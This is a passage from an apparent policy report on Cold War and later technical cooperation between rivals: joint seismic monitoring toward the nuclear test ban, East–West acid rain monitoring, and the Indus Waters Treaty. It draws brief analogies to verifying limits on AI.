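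Carter kept the agreements of the 1970s in place so that activity could grow again. The 2022 policy went further by cutting working relationships with Russian state institutions, which include most of the country's leading research institutes.

The space station was the main exception. Science News' *50 years ago, the United States and Soviet Union joined forces* (2022) traces the partnership to Apollo–Soyuz, but the two countries depend on each other far more than they did in 1975. Russian modules and cargo ships have provided much of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, and the American side supplies part of the Russian segment's electricity. In July 2022, five months into the war in Ukraine, NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to fly each other's crew members. Both sides had a strong practical reason to keep the station running, but neither changed its policy on Ukraine to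 protect it.

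## Seismologists and the limits on nuclear testing

Unlike the subjects of most détente-era science agreements, seismology had a bearing on weapons, because a government that wanted to ban nuclear tests first had to know whether another country could carry one out in secret. Seismologists from both sides of the Cold War worked on that problem together, on and off, between 1958 and 1996. Governments eventually agreed to ban all nuclear explosions, so this is the case in which technical cooperation between rivals came closest to producing a limit on weapons.

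### The Geneva Conference of Experts

In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Public alarm about fallout pushed both superpowers to consider a test ban. The United States wanted a system of controls before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the agreement first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides work out how to monitor a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but he accepted the proposal in May.

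Scientists from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The scientists soon agreed on how to detect explosions in the air and under water. Underground explosions were much harder to detect, since a deep one releases no fallout and its only sign is seismic waves like those of a small earthquake. The experts had data from only one underground explosion, a 1957 American test called Rainier, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

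The scientists planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first rise at every distant station, whereas an earthquake makes it fall at some of them. Identifying smaller explosions would require more stations. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 control posts on land, plus ten ships, which he expected to identify 90 per cent of five-kiloton events. The conference recommended a system based on his plan.

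Inspectors would have to visit the site of each event that remained unexplained. The Soviet side estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. The experts did not settle who could order a visit. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

Even so, the agreement raised hopes. Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that scientists from rival countries could find a common language once someone had stated a problem in scientific terms. Mitrany had assumed much the same about the experts in the agencies he proposed. Formal talks on a test ban opened on 31 October 1958, and the three nuclear powers stopped testing within days.

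### How the agreement came apart

Just before the talks began, the United States had set off several more underground explosions in Nevada in the Hardtack II series. The results were discouraging, and in January 1959 American diplomats told the Soviets that the Geneva network would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not five. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions.

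The problem then got worse when scientists found a way to cheat. Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban, had suggested that scientists at the RAND Corporation study how to hide a test. Albert Latter and his colleagues there calculated that a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would not permanently deform the surrounding rock, and that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. With this method, called decoupling, a 300-kiloton explosion could pass for a one-kiloton explosion.

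In November 1959 the scientists met again to discuss the new evidence. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they argued about seismographs, about which measurements to discard and even about how to define magnitude. Each side fitted its own line to the data, relating an explosion's magnitude M to its yield Y in kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
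- Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The two lines cross at about 45 kilotons and move apart as explosions get smaller. At one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the American estimate of the magnitude is 3.65 and the Soviet one is 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, so this difference led to very different earthquake counts. The Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year exceeded the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet scientists put the number at 3,000.

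Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, although some of the Americans strongly favoured a ban. One of them, Hans Bethe, even presented the theory of decoupling. The records contain no evidence that the Soviet experts disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had instructed its experts to emphasise disagreement. Although the scientists used the same methods, they could not give their governments the same advice. They had so few data that they could defend different assumptions in good faith, as could happen in early tests of dangerous AI capabilities.

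Later evidence favoured the Soviet side on how many earthquakes would be confused with explosions. Richards and Zavales estimated that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists cannot distinguish from five-kiloton explosions is about zero a year. The Americans were right that decoupling works, but they overestimated how well. The largest recorded reduction in seismic signal is a factor of 70, in a salt dome. Decoupling was also hard to arrange. An American project budgeted a year and $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for a 100-ton explosion, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity.

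### Inspections and the treaty of 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests large enough to identify, above magnitude 4.75. In March the Soviet Union agreed to a joint research programme and accepted the threshold on condition that nobody carried out smaller tests either. But the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union offered three and regarded foreign inspectors as likely spies. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

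Scientists outside the official talks suggested a way around the problem. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from East and West to discuss nuclear dangers in private. At a meeting in London in 1962, three American and three Soviet participants proposed placing sealed, automatic seismic stations in each country. The Soviet government took up these "black boxes" within months and offered three sites. The United States was interested but would not accept them in place of inspections. By early 1963, President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections a year and Khrushchev was offering two or three.

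That gap looks small enough to close, but a compromise might have failed in the US Senate, where opposition to a comprehensive ban was strong. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Kennedy's envoy made one last attempt at a full ban and brought the seismologist Frank Press to Moscow, but his hosts said that all the Soviet seismologists were away. The negotiators agreed on the partial ban in ten days. It included no monitoring arrangements because each country could detect the forbidden tests by its own means.

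The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The American military chiefs demanded an extensive programme of underground testing as a condition of their support, and Kennedy agreed. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, an average of about one a week.

The wish to detect those tests also transformed seismology. The US government increased its spending on the field more than thirtyfold and equipped about 125 stations around the world with standard instruments. Seismologists found that they could tell explosions from earthquakes much better by comparing different kinds of waves than by looking at the first movement of the ground. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average about six times as strong. By the late 1960s, according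 to Richards and Zavales, monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963. Governments took almost thirty more years to agree on a comprehensive ban, so better detection was not enough to produce one.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

After an inconclusive meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that seismologists needed a permanent group with a formal mandate. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included specialists from the United States, the Soviet Union, their allies and neutral countries. The group was to design an international system for exchanging seismic data, but it had no power to negotiate a treaty.

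*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by a member of the Group, describes how the Group divided its data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, such as its arrival time, strength and frequency, which every station would report routinely. Level II was mainly the full recording of the waves, which a country could request when an event looked suspicious. The division was partly practical, because the telex links of the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second. At that rate, it would have taken more than three days to send the 3.1 megabytes that the Group's system could carry in a day by 1991.

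The Group held its first global trial in 1984, using mostly Level I data sent over the world's weather network. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings and satellite links. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. A much larger prototype began running in January 1995, with plans for 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. Governments had begun negotiating a comprehensive ban a year earlier, ten years after the first trial.

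The work continued through very bad periods in relations between the superpowers. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts' *Third Report to the Conference on Disarmament* won unanimous approval in March 1984, a few months after Soviet negotiators had walked out of talks on nuclear missiles. The Group had also carried on when talks on a test ban between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which began in 1977, collapsed in 1980. Given those talks, VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), a paper from a London institute that studies treaty monitoring, is slightly too strong in saying that the Group began with "little or no political appetite" for a ban.

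Until the 1990s this was close to what Schmitter called encapsulation. The Group got better at its original task and gained members, but it gained no authority. Its official status still helped because it let governments pay for stations and trials and keep sending the same people for years.

### Stations in Kazakhstan and the joint experiment

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran negotiated for the NRDC. His main Soviet partner was Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who also advised Gorbachev.

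American university seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan that July and later added two more stations around the Soviet test site. They found that the hard rock there carried high-frequency waves very well, which makes small explosions easier to detect. But there were no nuclear tests to record at first, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, Soviet officials made the Americans switch off their instruments during the explosions. The stations mattered more as a precedent than for the data they collected. The two governments had argued since the late 1950s over monitoring stations on Soviet territory without setting any up, and now the Soviet government had let a private group install them.

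The official joint experiment of 1988 had a different purpose. In 1974 the superpowers had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was still stuck in the Senate during the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating. Much of the dispute was about how the rock at each test site affected estimates of a bomb's yield. By estimates that Richards and Zavales cite, an explosion of Y kilotons has a magnitude of about 3.92 + 0.81 log Y at the Nevada site and 4.45 + 0.75 log Y at the Soviet site. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08, but an analyst who applied the Nevada formula to it would get about 470 kilotons, three times the limit. American officials corrected for part of this difference but disagreed about how much to allow.

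To settle the matter, each government let the other's specialists measure an explosion at its test site, in Nevada in August 1988 and in Kazakhstan in September. The specialists buried a cable near the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. This gave a direct estimate of the yield to compare with the seismic signal. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiment helped bring the treaty's limit into legal force, but both sides had promised to respect it long before.

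### How scientists reached leaders

In "The Emergence of Cooperation" (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler describes an epistemic community of American strategists and scientists, many of them at RAND, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By about 1960 they had concluded that enemies could make war less likely by limiting weapons that tempted either side to strike first. Several of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and they passed their ideas to Soviet colleagues through Pugwash and similar meetings. Adler credits them with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, a limit that the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had dismissed in 1967.

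Adler's experts began as a national group and needed sympathetic politicians to put them in office. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argues that similar advice succeeded at some times and failed at others mainly because of how each state was organised. The Soviet system gave outsiders very few ways to reach the leadership, but a leader who accepted an idea could put it into practice quickly. American scientists could easily reach members of Congress and the press, but so could their opponents in the weapons laboratories and the Pentagon.

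Under Brezhnev, the military controlled most information about weapons, and the leadership seldom welcomed unofficial advice about them. Gorbachev, by contrast, wanted to reduce the burden of the arms race and chose advisers such as Velikhov, who had known American scientists for years. Evangelista argues that these contacts encouraged Gorbachev to stop testing, extend the halt and accept foreign monitors. His evidence, which includes Soviet documents and interviews, is more direct than most evidence for the value of scientific exchanges. It is still hard to say how much the scientists persuaded Gorbachev and how much he used them to support what he already wanted.

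The same explanation accounts for the limits of their success. Scientists who could influence Gorbachev could not stop American tests, and he resumed Soviet testing after the United States had kept testing for 18 months.

### Whether monitoring produced the 1996 treaty

By the early 1990s political conditions had changed. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, and a large protest movement in Kazakhstan helped close the main test site in 1991. In 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests and set a date for ending them. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in January 1994. In 1995 the countries without nuclear weapons agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely and expected a test ban in return.

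A ban had also become a smaller sacrifice for the United States, which had carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions. Its laboratories expected to maintain its weapons with computer models and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. France and China each completed a final series of tests before signing.

None of these changes came from joint seismology, and the American moratorium began before any global network existed to check it. Monitoring therefore did not produce the political will for a ban, but it made a treaty much easier to write once governments wanted one. The negotiators had a tested seismic design, which they used as the model for the treaty's three other networks, for detecting airborne sound, underwater sound and radioactive particles. They finished in August 1996, after about two and a half years. Without the Group's trials, they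 would probably have had to argue about the technology again while the political opportunity passed.

India blocked consensus in Geneva because the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to disarm. The UN General Assembly instead adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international physicians' group, calls this an unusual ending. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, and opponents again argued that it was impossible to verify, even after international experts had worked on the question for twenty years.

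The case is also weaker evidence for spillover than it first appears, because the seismologists' work concerned weapons from the start, as did the academies' private arms control talks. It supports the narrower claim that rivals can work out how to verify a limit long before they are ready to accept it.

### The treaty since 2025

The treaty has 188 signatories but is not in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. They include the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, no country has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since North Korea in 2017. The treaty's monitoring system is running provisionally, and 307 of its 337 planned facilities were operating in February 2026, according to the CTBTO (2026), which runs it.

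This restraint has come under pressure. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discussed whether he meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests, and noted that later statements from his officials had not made this clear. Russia also threatened to resume testing, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

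In February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its old test site, and of using decoupling to hide it. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, notes that this was the first direct American accusation that China had violated the treaty. The monitoring system had recorded two tiny seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. China denied the charge, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) reported its ambassador's statement that the system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion. This does not clear China, because the system can identify explosions only from about 500 tonnes of TNT upwards, and the two events were far below that level. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

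Decoupling is therefore a concern again. Setting off a bomb in a cavity in hard rock, such as the granite at Lop Nur, might reduce the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-ton explosion could look like one of about 10 tons. On 30 September 2026 the US government set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect such tests. The agency in charge, NNSA (2026), presented the experiment as a way to keep America "unmatched in detection" and mentioned no foreign partners in its announcement.

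The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only after it enters into force. In *The CTBT at 30* (October 2026), the Arms Control Association urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites in the meantime. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China that month to accept reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. If the visits included Lop Nur and the Nevada site, specialists could look for evidence that seismic stations cannot provide.

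## Joint monitoring of acid rain between East and West

European countries on both sides of the Cold War began measuring acid rain pollution together in 1977. Eight years later, in 1985, the Soviet Union and several of its allies joined much of Western Europe in a binding promise to reduce it. By comparison, seismologists from rival countries worked on detecting nuclear tests for almost forty years before governments agreed to a full ban.

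Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide, which turns to acid in the air and can travel more than a thousand kilometres before it comes down. In the 1960s scientists began to connect this pollution with Scandinavian lakes that had turned acid and lost their fish. Many power stations had built tall chimneys to reduce pollution nearby, but these sent the sulphur further away. Norway and Sweden could not solve the problem themselves, and an agreement among Western countries would not have been enough because some of the sulphur came from communist countries.

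### Why Moscow wanted a convention

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the governments of East and West accepted Europe's post-war borders and promised to respect human rights and to cooperate in fields including the environment. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union proposed a series of high-level European conferences on the environment, transport and energy. Several Western governments dismissed the idea as propaganda from a country that was breaking its promises on human rights.

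*Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a United Nations history, includes participants' accounts of what followed. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet negotiator, recalls that his country's experts looked for a subject that would win Western support and chose acid rain because the Nordic countries cared about it. A Soviet study had also found that the country received several times as much sulphur from the west as it sent there, and that acid rain cost its farms more than $150 million a year. The Swedish negotiator Lars Björkbom doubts that environmental concern had much to do with the proposal. He thinks both blocs wanted to keep talking as détente faded, and saw the environment as a subject unlikely to upset the balance between them.

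The Norwegian environment minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, visited the Soviet Union in early 1978. The two governments agreed that Norway would propose a convention, because Western Europe distrusted Soviet initiatives, and that the Soviet Union would persuade its allies to support it. Britain, France and West Germany resisted, and the British delegation questioned whether the pollution crossed borders. The first joint measurements, at the end of 1978, made that position very hard to defend. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia were as reluctant as Britain to promise emission cuts.

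In November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. Its members "shall endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent" air pollution. The Nordic countries had asked for specific cuts, but the others refused and also struck out a provision for negotiating cuts later. That left research, exchanges of information and EMEP, a monitoring programme that had already started.

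### Whose sulphur fell where

An instrument in Norway can record how much sulphur lands there but not which country it came from. To trace the source, EMEP combined measurements with a computer model. Governments estimated how much sulphur dioxide each square of a map grid emitted. Modellers then used weather records to follow the air from each square and calculate where the sulphur came down. They compared the results with readings from the stations to judge how reliable they were. A centre in Norway coordinated the chemical measurements and had the national laboratories test their methods against one another, so that a reading from Hungary could be compared with one from Sweden.

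The modellers repeated the calculation for each country's emissions to produce a table of sources and receivers, which some of them called a "blame matrix". The figures below, in thousands of tonnes of sulphur, come from the table for 2000.

| Sulphur falling on | From Norway | From Britain | From Poland | From Russia | From elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 3.7 | 13.3 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 45.2 | 74.3 |
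| Britain | 0.0 | 131.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 59.6 | 191.7 |
| Poland | 0.2 | 8.3 | 226.9 | 2.0 | 152.4 | 389.8 |
| Russia | 0.8 | 15.3 | 112.6 | 489.9 | 787.7 | 1,406.3 |

Norway emitted only 5 per cent of the sulphur that fell on it (3,700 of 74,300 tonnes). Sulphur deposition decreases roughly in proportion to emissions, so a 30 per cent cut in Britain would have spared Norway about 4,000 tonnes, slightly more than Norway could have achieved by ending its own emissions. But almost none of Norway's sulphur reached Britain, so Norway could not offer a cut of its own in exchange. Less than a quarter of Britain's sulphur fell on Britain itself, and much of the rest fell into the sea. In the east, Poland sent Russia 56 times as much sulphur as it received from Russia, which fits what Soviet scientists had found in the 1970s.

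### What the Soviet Union kept secret

The model needed emissions data for every grid square, which the Soviet Union would not supply because the data would have revealed where its industry was. At a meeting in Oslo in November 1978, Soviet specialists offered instead to report the country's total emissions and to calculate for themselves how much sulphur crossed the western border, for each 150-kilometre stretch and at least every six hours. The other countries accepted. A centre in Moscow made these calculations, and until 1991 it made them for the Soviet Union's allies too. Sokolovsky believes that the United States was just as unwilling to hand over detailed data.

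The Cold War also obstructed the work in smaller ways. EMEP's experts had trouble getting permission to visit stations in the Eastern bloc, and American export controls delayed a computer that the Moscow centre needed.

Western scientists therefore had to rely on a Soviet calculation from data they could not see. They had a partial check, because stations in Finland or Norway could detect sulphur that crossed the border. AI offers much less evidence of this kind, because a rival can measure little from outside when a government keeps a model inside its own laboratories.

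### The 30 per cent club

In June 1983, at the first meeting after the Convention came into force, Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that every member cut its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent from the 1980 level by 1993. West Germany, which had resisted the Convention, now supported cuts. Many Germans had become convinced that air pollution was killing their forests, a fear known as *Waldsterben*. Dieter Jost, a German negotiator, admits that years of scientific papers on acid deposition had not roused the public, but a run of magazine articles did. Canada and nine European countries formed a "30% Club" in March 1984, and Soviet ministers gave their general support at a conference in Munich that June.

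The target required little extra effort from the Soviet Union. Its planners already expected emissions in the European part of the country to fall by at least 43 per cent by 1993, because power stations there were switching from coal and oil to natural gas. They had considered installing equipment to remove sulphur from chimney gases at a large plant in Ryazan, but rejected it as too expensive. The protocol also let a country choose between cutting its total emissions and cutting the amount that crossed its borders. The Soviet Union wanted the second option, which a government could meet by burning cleaner fuel in its border regions without changing anything further inland.

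Björkbom suspects another motive. NATO was preparing to put new American missiles in West Germany, and many of the West Germans who objected to the missiles also worried about the forests. The United States and Britain opposed the 30 per cent target, so by supporting it Moscow could appeal to the West German public against those two allies. Björkbom attended the meetings but cites no documents, and bases this suspicion only on the timing and the Soviet bloc's sudden change of position.

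About twenty countries signed the protocol in Helsinki in July 1985, but Britain, the United States and Poland did not. All the parties met the target by 1993, and together they cut their emissions by more than half.

Britain and the United States had objected that no scientific finding supported a cut of 30 per cent, and Björkbom concedes that they were right. According to Jost, officials in Munich settled on the figure in one afternoon and evening, after working out that cleaning the gases from power stations would reduce emissions by about that much in most countries. EMEP had established that the pollution crossed borders, which made a common limit reasonable. But alarm over German forests did more to bring about the limit, and governments based the size of the cut on what they thought they could manage.

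### From equal cuts to critical loads

A second protocol, signed in Sofia in 1988, froze emissions of nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain, at their 1987 level. This goal was more modest than the first protocol's. *A Tale of Two Collectives* (Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent, 1997) compared sulphur with nitrogen oxides in 25 European countries and concluded that sulphur was easier to control. Its model treats each country as a single decision-maker, and it worked less well for nitrogen oxides, probably because so much of that pollution comes from millions of separate vehicles.

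Equal percentage cuts also waste money, because a tonne of sulphur does far more damage on some soils than on others. In the late 1980s the members began to map "critical loads", the most pollution that each ecosystem can receive per year without likely long-term harm. Sokolovsky, whose government had also concluded that identical obligations were unproductive, chaired a new working group on how to use the maps.

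The negotiators relied mainly on RAINS, a computer model that scientists from East and West had been developing since 1983 at a research institute near Vienna. RAINS combined the critical loads with EMEP's table and with estimates of what each further cut would cost in each country. The model showed that no feasible policy could bring pollution below the critical load everywhere. Norway therefore suggested closing the same share of the gap in every grid square, and the members settled on 60 per cent as the starting point for negotiations. If D is the amount of sulphur falling on a square and L is its critical load, the target is:

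- Target = D − 0.6 × (D − L)

A forest that receives 20 kilograms per hectare and can tolerate 5 has an excess of 15. Removing 60 per cent of that excess lowers the deposit by 9 kilograms, to a target of 11.

RAINS then searched for the cheapest set of cuts that would meet all the targets. Suppose that cutting a tonne of sulphur emissions costs €600 in country A and €300 in country B, but that 300 kilograms of each tonne emitted in A lands on the forest, compared with only 50 kilograms of each tonne emitted in B. Keeping a tonne off the forest then costs €2,000 if A makes the cuts and €6,000 if B does, so A should cut first even though its cuts cost twice as much per tonne of emissions.

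The resulting protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, required very unequal emission cuts. Germany promised to cut by 87 per cent and Greece by 4 per cent, according to Patt. The modellers estimated that this approach saved several billion euros a year compared with equal percentage cuts that protected nature to the same degree. This time joint science had shaped the limits, but the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the Oslo protocol is weak evidence of what rivals will accept.

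By 2004 the Convention had eight protocols, which also covered heavy metals and long-lasting chemicals such as DDT. Its members still decide by consensus, each state chooses which protocols to join, and the committee that reviews compliance cannot enforce it. By Schmitter's measures, the Convention's scope grew while its common authority stayed low, which is close to spill-around. Yet its members accepted binding limits on their own conduct, which many organisations with more authority have never obtained from their members.

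### Did the protocols reduce emissions?

European emissions of sulphur dioxide fell by 87 per cent between 1980 and 2014, according to AirClim's *European emission trends updated*. Much of that fall would have happened without any protocol, because several countries replaced oil and coal with nuclear power or gas after the oil crises of the 1970s, and heavy industry collapsed across Eastern Europe in the early 1990s.

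Levy (1993), in *European acid rain*, argued that the negotiations nonetheless changed policy through what he called "tote-board diplomacy". Just as a racecourse tote board displays the current betting, the protocols made public which governments had committed themselves, which embarrassed those that had not. Britain's shift from refusing to sign in 1985 to supporting deeper cuts in 1994 seems to fit this argument, but Björkbom attributes it mainly to the government's victory over the coal miners' union, which left the government free to reorganise the energy industry.

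Statistical studies face the same difficulty as studies of shared memberships and peace, because the countries that join may be those whose emissions are already falling. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005) tried to correct for this in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*. They found that countries that ratified the 1985 protocol cut their emissions substantially, but that the protocol itself had no discernible effect.

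Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, reached the opposite conclusion. She compared each ratifying country with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of non-ratifying countries whose emissions had previously followed a similar path. Ten years after the starting point, the ratifying countries' sulphur emissions were 22 per cent lower than their twins', and their nitrogen oxide emissions were 18 per cent lower. She thinks an earlier study missed the effect on sulphur mostly because it gave each country its own trend line, which absorbed gradual cuts.

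Isaksen's result for sulphur depends heavily on the starting date. She counts from 1980, the protocol's base year, reasoning that governments began to act before they signed anything. If she counts from 1987, when the protocol came into force, the effect is small and statistically insignificant. The whole gap had also opened by 1985, the year governments signed the protocol. The Convention may have prompted those early cuts, but nuclear plants ordered in the 1970s could have produced some of them. Isaksen also acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may have been readier to ratify.

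The Sofia protocol's effect on nitrogen oxides is also open to doubt. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* compares the protocol with a European Union directive on air pollution and attributes the protocol's apparent success to the directive, which the Union could enforce.

The negotiations probably led some West European governments to cut emissions sooner or further than they otherwise would have. There is much less reason to think they had this effect on the Soviet bloc. Isaksen leaves out the former Soviet republics because the collapse of their economies would distort the results, and Sokolovsky's own account suggests that Moscow promised less than it already planned to do.

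### Why sulphur was easier to limit than weapons

Burning dirty coal saved a government money but gave it no military advantage, so each side could tolerate the other doing less to cut sulphur dioxide emissions. In 1985 the Soviet Union accepted a limit that the United States and Britain had refused. It would hardly have done the same with missiles, and neither the United States nor China is likely to restrain its most capable AI systems while the other continues without limits.

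Governments also had reasons of their own to cut sulphur emissions. Sulphur damaged crops, forests and buildings in the countries that emitted it as well as abroad, and switching to natural gas or installing cleaning equipment could eliminate much of it at a reasonable cost. Even so, military secrecy affected the monitoring of chimney smoke, which posed little threat to national security, and the Soviet Union withheld its detailed emissions data until the Cold War ended.

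## The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty in 1960 to share the rivers of the Indus basin, and they kept to it through three wars. It became the standard example of technical cooperation between enemies. Unlike a cut in sulphur emissions, which can benefit everyone, a larger share of a river for one country usually means a smaller share for the other. The cooperation lasted anyway, but it never spread to other subjects, and India suspended the treaty in April 2025.

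### Lilienthal's proposal

The partition of British India in 1947 drew a border through one of the world's largest irrigation systems. Many canals in Pakistan's part of Punjab got their water from works on the Indian side. On 1 April 1948, the day after a temporary agreement expired, the Indian province of East Punjab shut off water to several of them. It restored the flow about five weeks later, but Pakistan now knew how easily India could cut off its water.

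David Lilienthal, an American lawyer, toured India and Pakistan in February 1951. He had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the river agency that Mitrany admired. That August he warned in a *Collier's* article, "Another 'Korea' in the Making?", that the quarrel over water could lead to war. Lilienthal thought the two governments were unlikely to settle the Kashmir dispute soon, but could agree on the rivers if they treated them as an engineering and business problem. Much of the water flowed unused to the sea, so better dams and canals could give both countries more. He proposed that a joint agency plan and run the basin as a single system, with money from the World Bank.

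The Bank's president, Eugene Black, took up the idea and persuaded both prime ministers to send engineers to talks, which began in Washington in May 1952. Black asked the two sides to approach the problem on a functional plane and leave politics out of it. The engineers still could not agree on a common plan, and in 1953 each delegation submitted its own. Both plans assumed that the rivers could supply a little under 120 million acre-feet of usable water a year (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres). The Indian plan gave India 29 million acre-feet, and the Pakistani plan gave India 15.5 million.

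In February 1954 the Bank's staff gave up on joint management and proposed dividing the rivers between the two countries. Pakistan would lose rivers that already watered its fields, so the negotiators spent much of the next six years arguing over who would pay to replace that water. The Bank and a group of mostly Western governments raised a fund of about $900 million for new dams and canals in Pakistan, to which India contributed £62 million. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru and President Mohammad Ayub Khan signed the treaty in Karachi on 19 September 1960. Lilienthal's framing of the problem had helped start the talks, but the engineers' shared methods did not determine how much water each country should get, and it was outside money that made the eventual division acceptable.

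### How the treaty works

India received the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej, which carry about 33 million acre-feet a year. Pakistan received the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about 135 million, or four-fifths of the total. The western rivers pass through territory that India controls before they reach Pakistan, so most of the treaty's detailed rules limit what India may do with them. India may use them to irrigate a fixed area of land and may store up to 3.6 million acre-feet of their water, less than 3 per cent of their annual flow. It may also build run-of-river power stations, which use the river's natural flow and hold back very little water.

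India and Pakistan disagree about how much water India's run-of-river stations may store. Such a station needs a small reserve, called pondage, so that it can generate more electricity when people want it. If a river carries 100 cubic metres of water a second in the dry season, a station that runs for 12 hours a day must hold back the other 12 hours' flow, which is 4.3 million cubic metres. If its designers assume that it will run on only one day a week, it must hold back six days' flow, or 52 million cubic metres. The second assumption makes the permissible reserve twelve times as large and gives India more control over when the water reaches Pakistani farms.

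India has a technical case for some of the dam features that worry Pakistan. Himalayan rivers carry a lot of silt, and gates placed low in a dam help engineers flush it out before it fills the reservoir. The same gates would let India empty the reservoir and then hold back the river to refill it. Engineers from both countries can agree on how such a gate works and still disagree about whether India should have one.

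Each country appoints a commissioner, normally an engineer, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission. They exchange river data, inspect each other's works and must meet at least once a year. The treaty sets out three stages for resolving disagreements. According to the World Bank, the commission deals with "questions", a neutral expert resolves "differences", and a temporary tribunal called a Court of Arbitration hears "disputes". The Bank helps to appoint the expert and some of the arbitrators, but it cannot enforce the treaty.

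### Separate rivers, separate management

Lilienthal's joint agency would have faced some of the pressures that the neofunctionalists described. If it stored water behind a dam in India to irrigate fields in Pakistan, the two countries would have had to agree each season on how much to release. They would also have had to share the costs and the electricity. Farmers and power companies on both sides would have had reason to lobby the agency, and its staff would have had reason to propose more joint projects.

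Dividing the rivers removed most of those decisions. India could dam and divert the eastern rivers almost as it liked, while Pakistan built canals to carry water from the western rivers to the fields that had lost their supply. The two countries needed only enough contact through the commission to check that each stayed within its rights. Each new canal also reduced the need for contact by making Pakistan less dependent on Indian works. In the coal and steel case, by contrast, a common market created problems that the members could only solve together.

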